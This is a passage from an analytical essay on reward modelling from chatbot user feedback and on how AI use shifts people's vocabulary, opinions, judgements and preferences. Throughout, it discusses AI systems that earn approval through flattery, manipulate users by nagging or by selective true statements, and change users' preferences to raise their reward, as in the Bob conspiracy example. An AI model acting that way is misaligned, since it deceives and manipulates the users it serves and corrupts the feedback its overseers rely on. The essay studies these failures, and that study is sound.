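| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IPS | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| SelectMix (designed for noisy labels) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets. Inverse propensity scoring alone barely helped, because it still treated uncopied answers as bad. A chatbot trained with ImplicitRM's scores also handled harmful requests more safely, scoring 0.93 on HarmBench compared with 0.84 for one trained with the simplest method, although another language model judged the responses.

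The simulated feedback was simpler than what the method is meant for. Satisfied users always acted, and dissatisfied users acted half of the time. The researchers then randomly hid or restored copies to set how common they were. A dissatisfied user never leaves a copy, so her chance of acting doesn't affect the data. Every satisfied user therefore seems to have had the same chance of leaving a visible copy, whatever she asked about. The test left out the difference between factual questions and casual conversation, which was one of the main reasons for developing ImplicitRM. In UltraFeedback, the "true preference" that the method recovered was a score from GPT-4.

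### Approval won by flattery

Suppose a company finds the right weights for its user feedback and uses them to compare two versions of its chatbot. The old version satisfies 50% of users. The new one gives the same advice but praises people for asking, and it satisfies 60%. With the right weights, the company measures both rates accurately and chooses the version that flatters users. The extra users really were satisfied, so the feedback has no errors or gaps to correct.

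Noise correction could remove the effect only if someone declared the extra approval a mistake. A company could have experts label a sample of flattering answers as bad, and CleanRM would learn that positive feedback on such answers is often wrong. The reward model would reward flattery less, but its scores would reflect the experts' view of flattery instead of the users'.

Another method, also called CausalRM, tries to separate the features of an answer that should affect its reward from those that shouldn't. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the method's scores depend much less on length and flattering phrases than those of other reward models. The method assumes that these features can be separated, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where tone doesn't affect whether the final answer is right. The assumption is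 harder to defend for a letter to a grieving friend, where a warm tone is part of what makes the letter good.

Correcting for flattery also requires knowing how the same user would have reacted to the same advice without the praise, which the feedback doesn't include. A company can show plain and flattering versions to random groups of users and measure how much approval the praise added on average, but it still has to decide whether that approval should count. If months of praise have led users to expect it, the plain version will also score lower than it would have at the start.

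### Who asks which questions

Users of a deployed chatbot choose their own prompts, which easily violates Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's unconfoundedness condition. Suppose lawyers ask 90% of a chatbot's questions about leases and tenants ask the rest. Given a short technical answer and a longer plain one, 80% of lawyers prefer the technical answer, but only 20% of tenants do. The technical answer wins 74% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A reward model that receives only the questions and answers learns to favor technical answers to all lease questions, including those from tenants, most of whom prefer plain answers.

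This would happen even if every user gave honest feedback every time, so correcting for response rates doesn't help. The company could record who is a lawyer and learn separate scores for the two groups, as long as it has enough feedback from tenants.

An earlier model may also have created the imbalance. Suppose tenants used to ask half of the lease questions, but many gave up because the answers were too technical. The technical answer would have won 50% of comparisons among the original users. Its share rose to 74% because the chatbot drove people away, even though nobody's taste changed. If the company knows the original mix, it can restore the 50% by weighting each remaining tenant's choice by 5 and each lawyer's by 5/9. This assumes that the tenants who stayed have the same tastes as those who left, which is doubtful given why they left.

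Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that simple reward models can fail under such conditions and that methods inspired by causal inference can make them more robust. Because observational data have inherent limits, they also recommend targeted interventions in data collection. A developer could, for example, ask randomly chosen people to judge answers to lease questions. This would break the link between the question and the rater's taste, but these raters may care less about the answer than a tenant facing eviction would.

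### Answers that no one has seen

Users can judge only answers that some model has produced, so positivity fails here too. Unlike a film site, which could in principle show every film to somebody, a chatbot could never show every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to show.

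The propensity in CausalRM covers only the chance that a user reacts to an answer she has seen. To estimate what people would think of other answers, a developer also has to account for the chance that the model produces each answer. Suppose the chatbot writes the tenant a blunt two-line refusal once in 10,000 attempts. If satisfied users respond 10% of the time, the company needs about 100,000 attempts to get one thumbs-up for a blunt letter, and that click would have to count 100,000 times. If the company has trained the chatbot never to be blunt, there will be no clicks on blunt letters to weight.

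A developer can calculate how likely its model was to write a given answer, so this part of the propensity is known. The weights are still hard to use because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A few answers with weights this large can dominate the estimate.

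In practice, developers rely on the reward model to extrapolate from answers people have judged to similar ones they haven't. This works reasonably well for small changes, but training pushes a chatbot towards whatever scores highest, which may be far from anything in the data. If users have seen only mild praise and liked it, a reward model may predict that they would like much more, and their past clicks can't show when they would find it cloying.

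Side-by-side comparisons have the same gap. When ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better, the user's choice shows only which of the two she prefers, and both may be polite compromises. A developer can add answers from other companies' models, although these may share the same tendencies, or have people write some of the answers. Without human-written answers, the comparisons can't show a strong preference for an answer that no model gives.

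## How much has AI use changed what people say and think?

Surveying random users, or paying people to write some of the answers, would fill some gaps in chatbot feedback. But most of those people have probably used chatbots too. If they have only picked up a few words from chatbots, their judgements may still be just as useful for alignment training. A changed opinion about one topic would distort labels on that topic, and a lasting change in what people want could distort nearly all labels. The evidence of change is strongest for word choice, weaker for opinions and nearly absent for lasting preferences.

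### Words

Written text is poor evidence of a change in people's vocabulary, because a chatbot may have written it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech instead in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. Their study, since extended to April 2026, covers 824,634 English podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. To find the words ChatGPT favors, they had GPT models edit human texts, nearly all from before ChatGPT's release, and counted which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

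They then estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had never existed. For "delve", they took other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses and combined them into a weighted average that had closely tracked "delve" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The average's values after that date are the estimate. If the average predicts that 7 episodes in 1,000 will contain the word and 10 do, the estimated effect is a 43% increase.

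| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%, but the 9% rise in the general sample is weak evidence. Use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell, as the word became notorious as a sign of machine writing and newer GPT models stopped favoring it. The fall doesn't make the later recordings organic, since someone who avoids "delve" because it sounds like a chatbot is still changing their speech in response to chatbots.

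Increases in the use of less notorious words have lasted longer. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise. The method still can't rule out that ChatGPT also affected the comparison words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which also found a moderate rise in unscripted speech, treats the link to AI as a plausible conjecture. It argues that firmer evidence would require following individual speakers for a long time and recording how much machine-written language they encounter.

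An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice, at least in the short run. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People pick up words from each other to a similar degree, but they don't usually all talk to the same few partners, as chatbot users do.

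Studies of writing mostly can't distinguish people who have picked up a chatbot's words from people who paste in its text. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words chatbots overuse became more common in news writing in most of those languages after ChatGPT's release, while matched comparison words did not. Journalists may have learned the words or let a chatbot edit their copy. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found fainter traces of writers' native languages in recent research abstracts, and much fainter ones after a model rewrote the abstracts. It did not test whether reading machine-written text has changed how researchers write on their own. A decline in chatbot-associated words is also ambiguous. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites a study in which eight words associated with ChatGPT became rarer in student reports in 2025, possibly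 because students were hiding their use of ChatGPT.

In a randomized trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who relied heavily on a language model clustered together in content, while essays written without one remained diverse. People who only asked the model for advice or used it like a search engine wrote essays closer to the unaided ones. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were no less satisfied with them, so satisfaction ratings wouldn't have revealed the change. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that even after people edited model drafts, the drafts remained closer to the model's style than to people's unaided writing.

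### Opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two received suggestions for continuing their sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a given sentence, people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone.

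Some of that effect came from convenience, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant most. But people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the posts of those who took four to six minutes shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favorable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

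After the task, Jakesch and colleagues also asked people what they had thought before it. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations, about two-thirds as much as it had shifted their current opinions. Researchers therefore can't rely on people's memories to recover their earlier opinions.

The survey took place in the same session, so a follow-up would have been useful. The researchers also expected few people to have entrenched views on the topic, and they had made the model strongly one-sided. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), this kind of assistant might influence writers by leading them to evaluate and elaborate on what it offers instead of searching their memories for something to say. If so, even a neutral assistant could affect which ideas appear in a text.

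Much larger experiments have since measured how far a conversation can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments where researchers told 19 language models to persuade people on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

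In one experiment, talking to GPT-4o immediately shifted people's opinions by about 10 points, and between 36% and 42% of that effect, or roughly 4 points, remained a month later. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can change opinions for longer than a single session. It probably overstates the effect of everyday use, because people who ask a chatbot for help with a letter are not usually talking to a model instructed to persuade them.

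But a developer can change how persuasive its model is without changing those orders. Hackenburg and colleagues found a 3.5-point gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but differed in later training. In another test, they used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn, which added 2.3 points for open models. By comparison, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

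Flattery from chatbots could affect both how people behave and the feedback they give. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that flattering chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the chatbot and their preference for it. A developer who trains a model on users' approval would then reward it for the flattery that changed those users.

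### Judgement

In the anchored ratings described earlier, people could see a prediction when they answered. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) tested whether an AI's bias affects the answers people give before they see the AI's answer, in experiments with 1,401 people.

In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Before working with the classifier, new participants chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged each group, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. By the last of six blocks of these trials, they chose "sad" 61% of the time in their initial answers,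 which they gave before seeing the classifier's.

Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased. The classifier had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people knew the answers came from an AI. When the researchers presented the classifier as a person, the share of "sad" answers reached only 55%.

The classifier had exaggerated the original bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot gave it accurate labels but flipped 3% of them towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they gave it random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. If the faces provide no usable clue, always choosing the more common label is the best strategy. A reward model fitted to the random labels would show only a slight preference for "sad", but a chatbot trained to maximize its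 score could still answer "sad" every time.

An AI can also improve people's judgement, so organic judgements are not necessarily more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about 2 points. The two effects were equally strong by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Their reports would therefore be a poor guide to which labels need correcting.

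The bias can also affect social judgements. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. The direction of the effect depends on the system. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI-written character descriptions that matched gender stereotypes strengthened those stereotypes in people, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed them.

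*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether an AI's influence continues after people stop using it. Participants classified simulated medical images with help from a system that consistently made one type of mistake, and they kept making that type of mistake when they later did the task alone. They knew the task only from the experiment. The effect may be smaller for people who can compare the AI's advice with their own experience, such as a tenant who has dealt with landlords for years and asks a chatbot about a dispute.

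### Tastes and recommenders

Recommenders have been widely used for much longer than chatbots, so they should provide better evidence of lasting changes in taste. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study at Facebook, combines a theory of drifting tastes with a large experiment on real users, but it assumes that tastes drift and does not measure the drift.

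In the model, the recommender gives each item a score *s* and predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a positive score, the user's actual probability of liking the item is

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is how easily recommendations sway her. With a score of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.2, the recommender predicts a 62% chance and the real chance is 69%. The recommender raises its score to match, her taste moves ahead again, and the process repeats. Items with negative scores move the other way. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the recommender's estimate of the user's tastes keeps growing more extreme and never settles. If $\gamma$ were zero, the recommender could simply learn her tastes and stop, so the result depends on the assumption that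 people drift.

The experiment involved people whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. For three weeks, Facebook cut the scores of such videos by 90% for about 37,000 of these users and changed nothing for another 37,000. The first group saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

The experiment deliberately showed people fewer of these videos, so the drop in viewing isn't evidence that they had come to want fewer. The rise in activity is consistent with the recommender having narrowed people's tastes, but it fits at least as well with the recommender having misjudged tastes that never changed. To distinguish between these explanations, Facebook could have shown both groups the same randomly chosen videos after the three weeks and compared their reactions.

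### How mutual trust can lock in a mistake

Each of these experiments covers only part of the feedback loop, but the lock-in model by Qiu and colleagues, introduced at the start, covers all of it. In that model, the group settles on a falsehood if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is greater than 1.

The threshold comes from following one piece of evidence around the loop. Suppose 100 users report their beliefs to one AI. The AI gives each report a weight of $\lambda_1$ and adds them up, and every user gives the total a weight of $\lambda_2$. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $100\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is 0.9, a measurement eventually counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. Every measurement is eventually overcounted by the same factor, so the errors still average out.

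If the factor is 1.1, the weight of old evidence grows by 10% with each trip. After 50 trips, the first measurements count about 117 times as much as they did at the start, while a new measurement counts once. The users keep taking accurate measurements, but the new measurements can no longer outweigh the errors in the earliest ones.

Applying this model to preferences takes some care because it concerns a quantity with a true value, and there may be no true value for how blunt a letter should be. The closest equivalent to a measurement is a person's own experience of which letters worked for her, and she may give that experience too little weight compared with what the chatbot and its other users seem to favor.

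Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people who consulted an authority that summarized the group's views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. The agents were language models told how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work in language, but not that people would behave the same way.

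### The WildChat test

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and GPT models on a free website. If the loop makes people's ideas more alike, the concepts in their messages should become less diverse, and the decline should steepen when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

They arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the ends of the branches and general groups nearer the root. The main measure of diversity is

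$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if random pairs have nothing in common except the root, and 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000. The main test covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

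The site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 three times during the period covered by the data. On the main measure, the trend in diversity showed a statistically significant downward bend at all three switches. Most other measures gave similar results, though one showed an upward bend at the last GPT-3.5 switch. Qiu and colleagues then compared the most active 1% of users with themselves over time, which helps to rule out a change in who was using the site as the explanation. Diversity was lower after version switches on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

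Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. People may have learned to use the models for more things, or may have taken some kinds of question to one model and some to the other. Such a split could lower diversity in one set of conversations and raise it in the other without anyone changing their mind. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

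Looking for sudden changes in the trend helps because most other influences change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If the new version refused more political questions, for example, people would stop asking them, and the measured diversity would fall. To isolate the feedback loop, researchers would need to compare two versions that were identical except that only one had learned from recent users.

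WildChat also records only what people typed into a chatbot, which is a limited sample of what they think. For example, someone who asks only about tax in March still has views on abortion. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. I think it justifies running a randomized experiment, but it is very weak evidence that anyone's values changed.

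### What to assume about human data from 2026

A developer who collects speech or unaided writing in 2026 should assume that chatbots have affected some of the vocabulary, at least in English. Yakura and colleagues go further, concluding that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor against model collapse. That seems right for word frequencies, but the rise of a few dozen words is little evidence about whether the range of human opinion has narrowed. In their experiment, players choosing between two names for an object picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, which hints that annotators may also lean towards answers whose wording a chatbot has made familiar.

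It is safest to assume that recent chatbot conversations about a topic can affect opinion labels on it. Suppose 30% of annotators discussed an issue with a chatbot a month ago, all the chatbots argued for the same side, and those annotators' answers are still shifted by 4 points on a 100-point scale. The average answer then moves by 1.2 points. This is small, and probably a high estimate for ordinary use, but collecting more labels wouldn't remove it. With 10,000 annotators and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 0.3 points, so the shift would look like a precise finding about what people believe. If the chatbots argued for different sides, much of the shift would cancel out.

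None of these studies shows that months of ordinary chatbot use change what people want, for example by leading the tenant to prefer compromise after a year of conciliatory letters. The longest follow-up of individuals in the persuasion experiments was one month, and it measured political opinions. This gap in the evidence doesn't justify assuming that the effect is zero. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, and one group would have to go without chatbots for the whole period.

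## What would count as an uninfluenced preference?

An uninfluenced preference could mean at least four things, which can pick out different preferences even in one person. A trial that kept one group of people away from chatbots for a year would show what those people wanted at the end of it, but those may not be the preferences a developer should try to recover from everyone else's data.

Suppose the tenant refuses in January to let her chatbot remember their conversations. By December she lets it keep everything, including her bank statements, and her concern about privacy has fallen from 80 to 30 on a 100-point scale. The chatbot correctly explained how she could delete stored data, which lowered her concern by 20 points. Whenever she hesitated, it also reminded her how much better its answers would be if it had a memory, which lowered her concern by another 25. Her friends got used to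 telling other companies' chatbots everything, and their example lowered it by 15. Then a break-in at her bank, which had nothing to do with AI, exposed customers' records and raised it by 10.

| Possible target | What it takes into account | Concern about privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference before she used the chatbot | None of these events | 80 |
| Her preference now if this chatbot did not exist | Friends, break-in | 75 |
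| Her preference now in a world with no AI | Break-in | 90 |
| What she would endorse on informed reflection | Explanation, break-in | 70 |

Real influences don't simply add up like this, but the example shows what each target leaves out.

Her preference before exposure is the only one anyone could have recorded, but it doesn't reflect the break-in and may not fit later questions. In January nobody had asked her about an assistant that reads her email and pays her bills. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that widely used language models change what values such as honesty and helpfulness mean in practice, so preferences expressed in the old terms may not fit the new situation.

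The preference she would have had without this chatbot fits the definition of organic data for a single model. But if she would otherwise have used a rival that gave the same explanation and reminders, her concern would still be 30, and this chatbot would seem to have had no influence. Every company could truthfully report no influence, even though AI as a whole had moved her by 60 points. Comparing her actual preference with the one she would have in a world without AI captures that combined effect, but such a world is much harder to imagine, and a question about a chatbot's memory would mean nothing to someone living in it.

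Informed reflection is the only target that keeps what the chatbot taught the tenant. The philosopher Richard Brandt described the ideal judge as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Nobody is ever in that condition. A developer could give her good information and plenty of time, but someone would have to choose the information, and she might well ask a chatbot to explain it.

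### Preferences that form when someone asks

All four targets assume that the tenant has a definite level of concern, but psychologists have good evidence that people often don't. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. People chose between two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

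Naming a price seems to draw attention to the sums of money at stake, which may be why people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In a later study, these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. Economists who tried to discredit the finding kept reproducing it, although others eventually made the reversals disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Preference data for language models could have the same weakness, since people who pick the better of two answers might rank them differently if they scored each one.

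Privacy preferences are just as easy to change. In *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which researchers gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the $12 card switched to the anonymous one. The tenant's answer in January may likewise have depended on whether the chatbot's memory was on or off by default.

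Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research of this kind that asking people for their preferences influences those preferences. The effect may not last. Simon (2008) suggests that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, without binding themselves in later ones. One answer from the tenant therefore can't show that her preferences have changed permanently.

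Researchers can still measure influence without knowing people's true preferences or assuming that they have any. Suppose 52% of people who have never used a chatbot keep the anonymous card, but only 40% of otherwise similar people do after using one for a year. The chatbot has then lowered that share by 12 percentage points. The comparison requires asking both groups the same question and giving them the same starting card.

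### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

A preference can be free of any model's influence and still be a poor guide to a person's good. If every landlord in the city demands bank statements, a tenant may stop minding because minding doesn't help. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes two lines of criticism. Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen draw their objection from the capability approach, which judges how well a life is going by what the person is able to do and be. By that standard, the tenant may have lost something even if she doesn't complain.

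Adapting is not always a mistake. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell which ones are. If the tenant considered how she had stopped minding and was content with the result, her preference would count as rational. In practice, this test also requires informed reflection, which is just as difficult to arrange here.

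Adaptation is especially worrying when a system learns from people's approval. Krueger and colleagues noted that such a system can gain approval by making people easier to satisfy. The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* points out that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them.

An imperfect baseline can still reveal whether a system has lowered people's standards. Suppose people who have never used the chatbot reject 40% of a fixed set of letters, and similar people who have used it for a year reject only 20%. The letters are the same, so the users have become easier to satisfy. That difference would be a warning even though the 40% may itself be too low, because tenants have learned to expect little from landlords. It would not prove harm, since users might have discovered that polite letters work.

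### Eight objectives for a person who can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, examines what happens when a system tries to satisfy preferences that it can also change. The usual framework for training such a system is the Markov decision process, in which an action *a* changes the state of the world *s*, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how she judges an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both:

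$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The transition function gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person, given the old states and the action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person may score the same action differently after their cognitive state changes.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30, while showing him theories gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him. Under his initial scores, showing him theories for three steps totals −300.

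The argument that converting Bob is best for him if the scores are right depends on adding the believer's points to the original Bob's as if they measured the same thing. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Carroll and colleagues use these and other cases to test eight objectives:

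| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob, even if there is only one step |
| The person's at the start | It makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
| The one the person would have had without the system | It makes Derek a poet |
| The person's at each moment, but without altering how their preferences would have developed | It does nothing in most of the examples |
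| The person's now, looking one step ahead | It shows clickbait that leaves users disillusioned |
| That of one version of the person, chosen by the designer | Someone has to choose, and it can still make Derek a poet |
| Every possible version's, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | It often does nothing |

Every objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The examples are small and use invented scores, so they show that these failures can happen but not how common they would be in a real product. They also show that recovering a preference correctly is not enough, because a system that maximizes Derek's ambition makes him miserable even though that ambition is organic.

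The hardest case for any purely mathematical solution is Diana's, which has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would forgive the trainer but not the system that converted Bob. No formula that uses only the scores and how they change can reach both verdicts, because its inputs would be identical in the two cases. Telling them apart requires other information, such as how the system brought about the change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that alignment should stop treating preferences as basic.

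### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. The chatbot's explanation of how to delete data looks like rational persuasion, because it gave the tenant a true and relevant reason to worry less. It is less clear that the reminders were rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into those based on bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and it includes nagging among its examples. If the tenant gave in because she was tired of the reminders, they worked by pressure.

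One influential theory defines manipulation as hidden influence, but the encyclopedia treats nagging and guilt trips as counterexamples because people generally notice them. If these are counterexamples, developers can't rule out manipulation by asking users whether they noticed the influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received context-based personalization felt more influenced by the AI, but recognizing the influence did not appear to help them resist it. Their other evaluations of the AI did not change, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have missed the effect.

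A chatbot can also manipulate people with true statements, by choosing which facts to mention. If the chatbot told the tenant how to delete her data but not that the company shares it with advertisers, she could reach a wrong conclusion from accurate sentences, and a detector of false claims would miss the problem.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes judging systems on their incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are probably the easiest for developers to examine, because they designed the training. If users who share more data get better answers and click thumbs-up more often, training on those clicks rewards the chatbot for wearing down users' reluctance to share, whether or not anyone intended it.

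Developers can also ask people what influence they accept. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively takes a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. An assistant could avoid trying to influence users and still explain how to delete data when someone asks.

### What a complete cleaning would delete

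Removing all AI influence would put the tenant's concern at 90. This would discard the effects of the reminders and her friends' example, but also those of the accurate explanation. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A model trained on the cleaned data could prevent a legitimate change by treating her as if she had never learned that she could delete anything.

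The explanation may not have changed the tenant's values. Kanwal and Tran separate momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. She may care as much as ever about being left alone, and have learned only that stored messages threaten this less than she thought. Treating this as a preference shift and correcting for it would put her earlier, mistaken belief back into the data.

Her December answer doesn't show how much of the change came from each cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a similar problem with moral judgements that changed over time. Some later judgements may be better considered than the earlier ones and some may be noise, and the right correction depends on knowing which. A developer could partly separate the causes by giving the chatbot's explanation, in writing, to people who have never used a chatbot. If their concern also fell by about 20 points,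 information alone could plausibly account for that much of the tenant's change.

A rule against all AI influence would lose the most information on questions about chatbots themselves. If people were asked whether a chatbot with a memory is worth the risk, the rule would keep only the answers of those who have never used one and so know the least about it.

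## Can uninfluenced preferences be estimated from influenced people?

Suppose a developer wants to know what people would prefer if its chatbot had never existed. It surveys a large sample of the chatbot's users, and 70% prefer a conciliatory letter to a blunt one. If the chatbot changed nobody's mind, 70% would have preferred the conciliatory letter without it too. But the organic share could be 50%, with the chatbot having persuaded two fifths of the other half. The survey results would be the same in both cases, so surveying more users would not show which is true.

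Economists who study advertising and political campaigns have the same problem. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, divide people into those who would give the answer in question with or without the message, those who give it only because of the message, and those who never give it. Nobody can sort individuals into these groups, because each person either received the message or didn't. The persuasion rate $\theta$ is the share of people won over among those who would not have given the answer anyway. If $q_1$ is the share giving the answer after exposure, the organic share is

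$$q_0 = \frac{q_1 - \theta}{1-\theta}.$$

With $q_1$ at 70%, the organic share is 70% if the persuasion rate is zero, 50% if the rate is 40%, and zero if the rate is 70%. The formula assumes no backlash, meaning that the chatbot never put anyone off conciliatory letters. If some users tired of politeness and switched to bluntness, the organic share could be above 70%.

### What weak assumptions can rule out

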